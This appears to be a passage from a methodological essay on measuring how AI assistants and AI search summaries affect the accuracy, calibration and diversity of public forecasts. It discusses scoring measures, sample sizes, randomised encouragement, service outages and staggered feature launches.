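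After each forecast, people report whether they recently asked an assistant about the topic or saw an AI summary on it. Asking this before the forecast could prompt them to check. Few people will remember every summary they glanced at, so some volunteers could install a browser extension that logs the summaries they see. General surveys of AI use are too broad to replace these questions. For example, *AI Assistants Are Rewriting Communication, Trust, and Work*, a University of South Carolina survey, found that 52% of US adults had used AI for work or study by December 2025, but that figure doesn't show how many had asked it about a specific topic such as next year's inflation.

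On the same day, the researchers put the questions to the main assistants. They should ask each one several times and in different words, because its answers vary. They should also ask some questions after stating an opinion, to see how far the answers shift toward it. They can't fill in missing answers later, since a newer version's training data may include the outcome.

Taking part in a repeated survey may change people's habits. Someone who expects monthly questions about inflation may start asking a chatbot about it. Comparing participants with a separate sample of people who answer only once would show how large this effect is.

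### What to calculate

The researchers can calculate the average Brier score, resolution, dispersion and the error of the average belief as before. Calibration needs more care because the usual calibration error can't be negative, so it doesn't show whether people are overconfident or underconfident. It also makes people with few forecasts look worse calibrated than they are. A perfectly calibrated person who gives 70% to each of 20 events will typically miss by about 10 points through luck alone. If AI users answered fewer questions than other people, they could look worse calibrated for that reason.

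A signed measure avoids both problems:

overconfidence = average confidence in the favoured side − share of favoured sides that were right

A 30% chance of "yes" counts as 70% confidence in "no". Errors in opposite directions can cancel out, so the researchers should also calculate this separately for moderate and very confident forecasts.

The share of people who decline to answer and the average distance between people's probabilities and the AI's also help to identify AI's role. That distance can shrink without anyone consulting AI, because people and assistants respond to the same news. A better test uses questions on which assistants disagree. If people copy their assistants, ChatGPT users' probabilities should be closer to ChatGPT's than to Gemini's, and Gemini users' probabilities should be closer to Gemini's.

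Questions on which models disagree shouldn't be hard to find. In *When Machines Disagree*, Cheng, Hu and Li (2026) gave six companies' models the same news headlines and asked how each would affect the company's share price. When the cinema chain AMC sold its stake in a Saudi joint venture, OpenAI's and Google's models predicted bad effects the next day, while the other four predicted good ones. Across all the headlines and measures, the standard deviation between models was 12% to 39% of the average score.

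The table shows what each hypothesis predicts when researchers compare people who have AI with similar people who don't.

| Measure | AI improves calibration | AI makes beliefs more alike | AI makes people overconfident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average individual Brier score | Falls, unless resolution also falls | Could go either way | Rises, unless resolution also rises |
| Overconfidence | Moves toward zero | Could go either way | Rises above zero |
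| Resolution | Need not change | Could go either way | Need not change |
| Dispersion | Could go either way | Falls | Could go either way |
| Error of the average belief | Could go either way | Could go either way | Could go either way |
| Distance from the AI's answer | Falls if people adopt well-calibrated answers | Falls if AI is the cause | Falls if people adopt overconfident answers |
| Share who decline to answer | Could go either way | Could go either way | Often falls |

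Several of these effects could appear together. For example, AI might lower the average Brier score from 0.23 to 0.21 and dispersion from 0.05 to 0.03, while raising overconfidence from 6 points to 9. People's beliefs would then be more accurate on average, more alike and more overconfident. But the squared error of the average belief, which equals the average Brier score minus dispersion, would be 0.18 both before and after, so anyone who tracked only the average belief would find no change in accuracy.

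### Why events matter more than respondents

Even a very large survey can't measure calibration well if it covers only a few events. Suppose a million people all give a 70% chance to each of 20 independent events, and 11 of them happen. The public looks overconfident by 15 percentage points, but a calibrated public would see 11 or fewer of the events happen about 11% of the time. Another million respondents wouldn't help, because they would be forecasting the same 20 events.

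If n independent events each have probability p, the standard error of the share that happen is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For events forecast at 70%, the standard error of the observed frequency is about 10 percentage points with 20 independent events and 2 points with 500. Related events provide less information than independent ones. For example, a single late swing in an election may push the results in ten states the same way. The earlier formula for people with correlated errors also works for events, so ten events whose outcomes have a correlation of 0.3 provide about as much information as 2.7 independent ones.

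| Number of events | Standard error, independent events (points) | Standard error, groups of ten related events (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 10.2 | 19.7 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 8.8 |
| 500 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 2,000 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

These errors apply to forecasts at a single probability, so a study that checks forecasts of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% separately needs hundreds of events at each.

Comparing two groups on the same events is easier, because they share much of the luck. Suppose one group's forecasts are off by e from the probability the evidence supports, and AI moves the other group's forecasts d closer to it. With enough people in both groups, the improvement in the Brier score reaches twice its standard error after about

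n = 16p(1 − p) / (2e − d)²

independent events. At p = 70%, moving from 15 points off to 10 points off takes only about 54 events to detect. Moving from 5 points off to exactly right takes more than 1,300. A one-year panel could therefore detect that AI corrects large public errors but could easily miss an improvement among people who already forecast well.

Dispersion and distance from the AI's forecasts can be measured before outcomes are known. The panel could therefore show within weeks that AI was making people's forecasts more alike, but learning whether the forecasts had improved would take much longer.

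The number of respondents matters when comparing groups. If people's probabilities for an event have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the average of 900 answers has a standard error of 0.8 points. But if only 15% of the panel get news from chatbots, the average for that group is based on 135 answers per question and has a standard error of 2.2 points.

Asking people about their own lives partly solves the shortage of events. If 1,000 workers each estimate their chance of losing their job within a year, researchers can check 1,000 outcomes instead of one. These outcomes aren't fully independent, because a recession would affect many workers at once, but they still provide far more information than one national unemployment figure. However, researchers can't record a standard AI answer to such a question, because the answer depends on what each worker tells the assistant.

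### Why comparing users with non-users isn't enough

People who choose to use AI differ from those who don't. *Will News Find Them With Generative AI?* found that people with more political interest, more trust in news and richer news diets used AI more for political information. These people would probably forecast politics better than others even without AI, so comparing users with non-users could make AI look more helpful than it is.

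The bias could also go the other way. Liberty Street Economics, the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reported on a February 2024 survey in which people who had used generative AI were more pessimistic about its effects on jobs and inequality. Using it may have made them more pessimistic, or people who were already worried about their jobs may have had more reason to try it. Adjusting for age, education and interest in politics would help, but it can't remove the effects of differences that nobody measured.

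The three main ways to measure the effect on a whole population are to randomly vary people's access to AI, study what happens when an AI service fails, and compare places that received an AI feature at different times.

### Random encouragement and random removal

In the simplest experiment, researchers give a random half of the panel a free AI subscription or regular reminders to use an assistant. Some people will ignore the encouragement, and some in the other half will use AI anyway. Suppose 50% of the encouraged group and 30% of the others consult AI, and the encouraged group's average Brier score is 0.002 lower. The estimated improvement among the people who used AI because of the encouragement is then 0.002 / (0.5 − 0.3), or 0.01.

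That division multiplies the sampling error by five, so the study needs 25 times as many people as one in which everyone follows instructions. The estimate also assumes that the encouragement affects forecasts only through AI use. But a monthly reminder to "ask AI about the economy" might also make people read more economic news. The result applies only to people whom an offer can persuade to use AI, who may differ from those who already use it every day.

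In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans who installed a browser extension for two weeks in early 2026. For a random group, the extension hid Google's AI summaries, called AI Overviews, and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Participants weren't asked to change anything themselves, and they generally didn't realise what the experiment had changed.

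Summaries appeared for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people clicked on ordinary results an average of 0.38 times per search when they saw the summary and 0.61 times when the extension hid it. Hiding the summaries didn't affect how satisfied people were with their searches. Another team could use Agarwal and Sen's method and add monthly forecasting questions.

The experiment also shows why removing AI is easier than imposing it. In a third group, the extension redirected every Google search to a conversational AI. Many people in this group dropped out, and others installed software to get around the redirect. Those who stayed probably liked AI more than average, so Agarwal and Sen treated this group's results as exploratory.

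*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), an earlier study without random assignment, found that people clicked on a result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. About 18% of searches in its 2025 panel produced a summary. The difference was in the same direction as in the experiment, but the study couldn't show how much of it the summaries had caused, because searches that trigger summaries differ from those that don't.

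*BallotBot*, by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, is the closest experiment to a test of public calibration. Before the November 2024 election in California, they randomly gave 1,463 people either the official voter guide or a chatbot that drew its answers from that guide. People with the chatbot answered 18% more of the in-depth questions about ballot measures correctly. Their overall confidence didn't change significantly, but they were about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer.

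A week later, people took a similar quiz without either tool, and the two groups' average scores were the same. The chatbot had helped people while they were using it but hadn't left them better informed than the guide did. A national panel should therefore ask people for forecasts at ordinary moments, as well as just after they have consulted AI. The California test also favoured the chatbot, since it worked from a reliable official source and the questions had known answers.

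No experiment of this kind measures every effect of mass use. People without AI still talk to people who have it and read news written with its help. If AI changes their beliefs too, comparing the two groups will underestimate its effect on the public. Researchers could encourage whole towns or groups of friends to use AI, but they would need many of them. Even this would miss effects on national news and on the data used to train later models.

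### Service outages

When ChatGPT fails without warning, millions of people lose access at once, usually for reasons unrelated to their beliefs. Several teams have used these failures to study financial markets. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) is one such study. According to SMU, the Singapore university where two of the researchers work, trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange fell by roughly 6% during eight major ChatGPT outages in 2023. The paper also found that AI-assisted trading made share prices more informative in the long run.

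*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) used ChatGPT outages to test whether AI makes investors' beliefs more alike. It compared each of 21 full outages in 2023 and 2024 with the same times of day on the previous five trading days. During outages, trading volume among small private investors fell by 5.6%, and share prices moved together less. Within industries, a single common pattern explained 14.1% of the variation in five-minute returns during outages and 20.8% at other times. Across the whole market, the figures were 11.4% and 17.0%.

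In a study of small private investors, He concluded that ChatGPT makes investors' beliefs more alike and that this leads to overreaction, because some price moves that followed these investors' selling later reversed. This seems to conflict with the finding that AI makes prices more informative, though the study covered only these investors and periods of up to five days.

The evidence on beliefs is indirect. He's measures of disagreement rose during outages, but they are based on the assumption that unusually high turnover is a sign that investors disagree. Private investors traded less during the same outages, so it isn't clear whose disagreement the measures captured. He also had no records of individual accounts and couldn't connect anyone's use of ChatGPT to their trades.

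Cheng, Hu and Li used ChatGPT outages to study the opposite possibility, that different AI models make investors' beliefs diverge. Shares that six models disagreed about tended to earn lower returns afterwards, and this relationship was 67% weaker during the outages. Both possibilities could be true if people who use the same assistant come to hold more similar beliefs while users of different assistants grow further apart. Researchers can't tell from market prices whether this happens, but they could from a panel that recorded which assistant each person used.

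Outages would be harder to use with a survey. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 AI service incidents across 30 providers from 2025 to 2026. Among 17 companies that make AI models, 709 disruptions lasted between one hour and 24 hours. They totalled 2,586.5 hours, or about 1% of the time for the average company. If 3,000 panel members each answered at a random moment once a month, only about 30 would answer while a particular assistant was down, and many of those wouldn't be its users. Researchers would do better to keep a short survey ready and send it as soon as an outage starts.

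Even a well-timed survey during an outage would measure only the effect of losing new answers. Someone who asked ChatGPT about the election yesterday still has the belief they got from it. Wu found a similar pattern among people who run automated cryptocurrency trading programs. On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of people releasing new programs fell to about two thirds of its usual level, but programs already in use kept trading. If forecasts didn't change during an outage, AI might have no effect on them, or its effect might last longer than the outage. Some people would also switch to another assistant, which would hide part of the effect.

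A government ban can last longer. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT on March 31, 2023. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that Italian firms with more exposure to the technology underperformed less exposed ones by about 9% during the ban. This result concerns companies' prospects rather than the public's beliefs. Other events in the country could also explain changes seen during a single ban, and far fewer people relied on AI in early 2023 than do now.

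### Staggered launches

Companies often launch AI features in one country before another, which lets researchers compare changes in the two places. Google made AI Overviews a standard part of search in the United States in May 2024 but didn't begin doing so in the European Union until early 2025. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used this gap to compare search traffic to about half a million English Wikipedia articles with traffic to their German versions, and did the same for French. After the launch, English traffic fell by 5.45% relative to German and 4.82% relative to French.

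The comparison is imprecise because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If the whole 5.45% fall occurred there, American traffic fell by nearly 14%. A study of beliefs would have the same problem. If summaries shift their readers' beliefs by 3 points but only a fifth of the population reads one on the topic, the national average shifts by 0.6 points, which is smaller than the panel's sampling error for a single question.

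Other events also affect beliefs more than they affect Wikipedia traffic. The United States held a presidential election six months after the launch, and Americans' expectations about inflation or immigration could have changed for many reasons that didn't apply in Germany. Comparing thousands of people in two countries doesn't solve this problem, because people in the same country share the same election and economy.

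Researchers can compare people's forecasts within a country on topics that trigger AI Overviews, Google's AI-written search summaries, with their forecasts on topics that don't. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) used a similar comparison to study Reddit. After AI Overviews launched, average daily comments per community rose from about 105 to 115 in the 70,683 communities that could appear in them and fell from 32 to 29 in the 34,329 adult-content communities that Google excluded. But Google decides which topics get summaries, and it may leave out the most uncertain or sensitive ones, where forecasts would change differently even without summaries.

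AI Overviews had reached more than 100 countries by early 2025, so researchers can study the effect of its launch only where someone was already collecting forecasts. For future launches, they need to start their surveys before the feature appears.

### What existing surveys and markets can show

The New York Fed's Survey of Consumer Expectations comes closest to a suitable survey. Liberty Street Economics describes it as a monthly survey of about 1,300 household heads, who are each replaced after a limited time. It asks for the "percent chance" of many events and, for inflation, asks people to spread their probability across a range of possible rates. The bank publishes the individual answers after nine months. The bank added questions about AI in February 2024 and November 2025.

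The main gap is that people forecast few separate public outcomes, since the questions cover inflation, house prices and their own finances. Monthly forecasts of inflation over the next 12 months also overlap, so a single jump in oil prices can make a year of them wrong. Adding ten varied short-term questions each month would give 120 events a year at modest cost. The bank could then ask people whether they had consulted AI about each topic.

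Researchers have begun to put household survey questions to AI models. Nakazono (2026), in *Real-Time Inflation Expectations*, registered a study for August 2026 to compare households' inflation expectations with those of generative AI in identical surveys. Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2026), in *Inflation attitudes of large language models*, compared answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo with the Bank of England's survey of households. These comparisons measure how far people's answers are from AI's, but determining whether AI influenced people's answers requires a record of who consulted it.

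ForecastBench, the forecasting test described earlier, has many more events. Bastani and colleagues found that they needed about 50 days of predictions to estimate a model's performance reliably. But the public forecasts on ForecastBench's leaderboard come from 2024, and the leaderboard shows only their median, not how much they varied or how overconfident individuals were. Some of the questions would also baffle most people. One question from September 2025 was whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before December 27 than in an average 30-day period over the previous year. An honest panel member would often answer "don't know", which is useful to record but leaves few forecasts to score.

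Surveys of misperceptions use statements about the past or present, so researchers can score the answers immediately. The one by Luettgau and colleagues also asked about trust and political extremism, which could show whether AI changes those as well as factual beliefs. To measure calibration, researchers would have to ask people for the percent chance that each statement is true, instead of how much they agree with it, and include about as many true statements as false ones. These surveys work best around elections, when enough people are asking AI about the subject. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that 13% of eligible voters used chatbots for information relevant to their choice in the 2024 general election, which is only about 325 people in a survey of 2,499.

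Prediction markets cover thousands of events and have years of records, but their prices reflect the beliefs of people who trade, especially those who bet more money. A price is also a single number, so it can't show how much the public disagrees. A market could stay accurate while most people became badly overconfident, as long as a few well-informed traders corrected the price.

Market prices can still serve as an estimate of the probability that the evidence supports. Researchers could measure how far the panel's forecasts are from the market price instead of waiting for outcomes, which would remove most of the luck from the scores. But assistants often repeat market prices, so people who consulted them would score well on questions with a market, even if AI made their other forecasts worse.

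### How well calibrated the public was before AI

There is no general measure of how well calibrated the public was before AI assistants became popular. The existing evidence covers a few economic questions, and the errors vary a lot between them.

The public seems to have been far too pessimistic about shares. YCharts' *US Expectations of Higher Stock Prices* (2025) reports that respondents to the New York Fed's survey put the chance of US share prices being higher in a year at just under 40%, on average over the long run. The S&P 500 rose in eight of the 11 calendar years from 2014 to 2024, or 73%. If the true chance had been 40% each year, shares would have risen at least that often only about 3% of the time. But with so few years, the standard error of the 73% is about 13 points, so the size of the public's mistake is uncertain.

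An assistant could correct much of this error just by telling people how often shares have risen in the past. But if the survey average climbed toward 70%, a long rise in share prices could be the cause instead, so researchers would need to know whether AI users' estimates had risen more than other people's.

People may forecast events in their own lives more accurately. Pettinicchi and Vellekoop (2019) matched workers' estimates of their own chances of job loss with administrative records of what happened to them. Workers predicted job loss quite well, particularly job loss that was followed by unemployment. Those who expected to lose their jobs also saved more and bought cheaper cars, so the probabilities they gave seem to reflect beliefs they acted on.

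People's forecasts can correctly reflect who is most at risk and still be wrong on average. In November 2026, Liberty Street Economics compared Americans' stated chances of finding or losing a job with actual rates from the Current Population Survey, a separate government survey. This kind of comparison can show whether the average belief is too high or too low, but not whether the people who saw the most risk were the ones who lost their jobs, because the forecasts and outcomes come from different people.

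Calibration can also drift for reasons unrelated to AI. *Can workers predict actual labour market outcomes* (2021) compared Australian workers' expectations of losing their jobs with estimates from a statistical model. The gap had been wider since about 2013 than before the 2008 financial crisis. A researcher who compared only one date before ChatGPT with one after could easily blame AI for a trend that had started a decade earlier.
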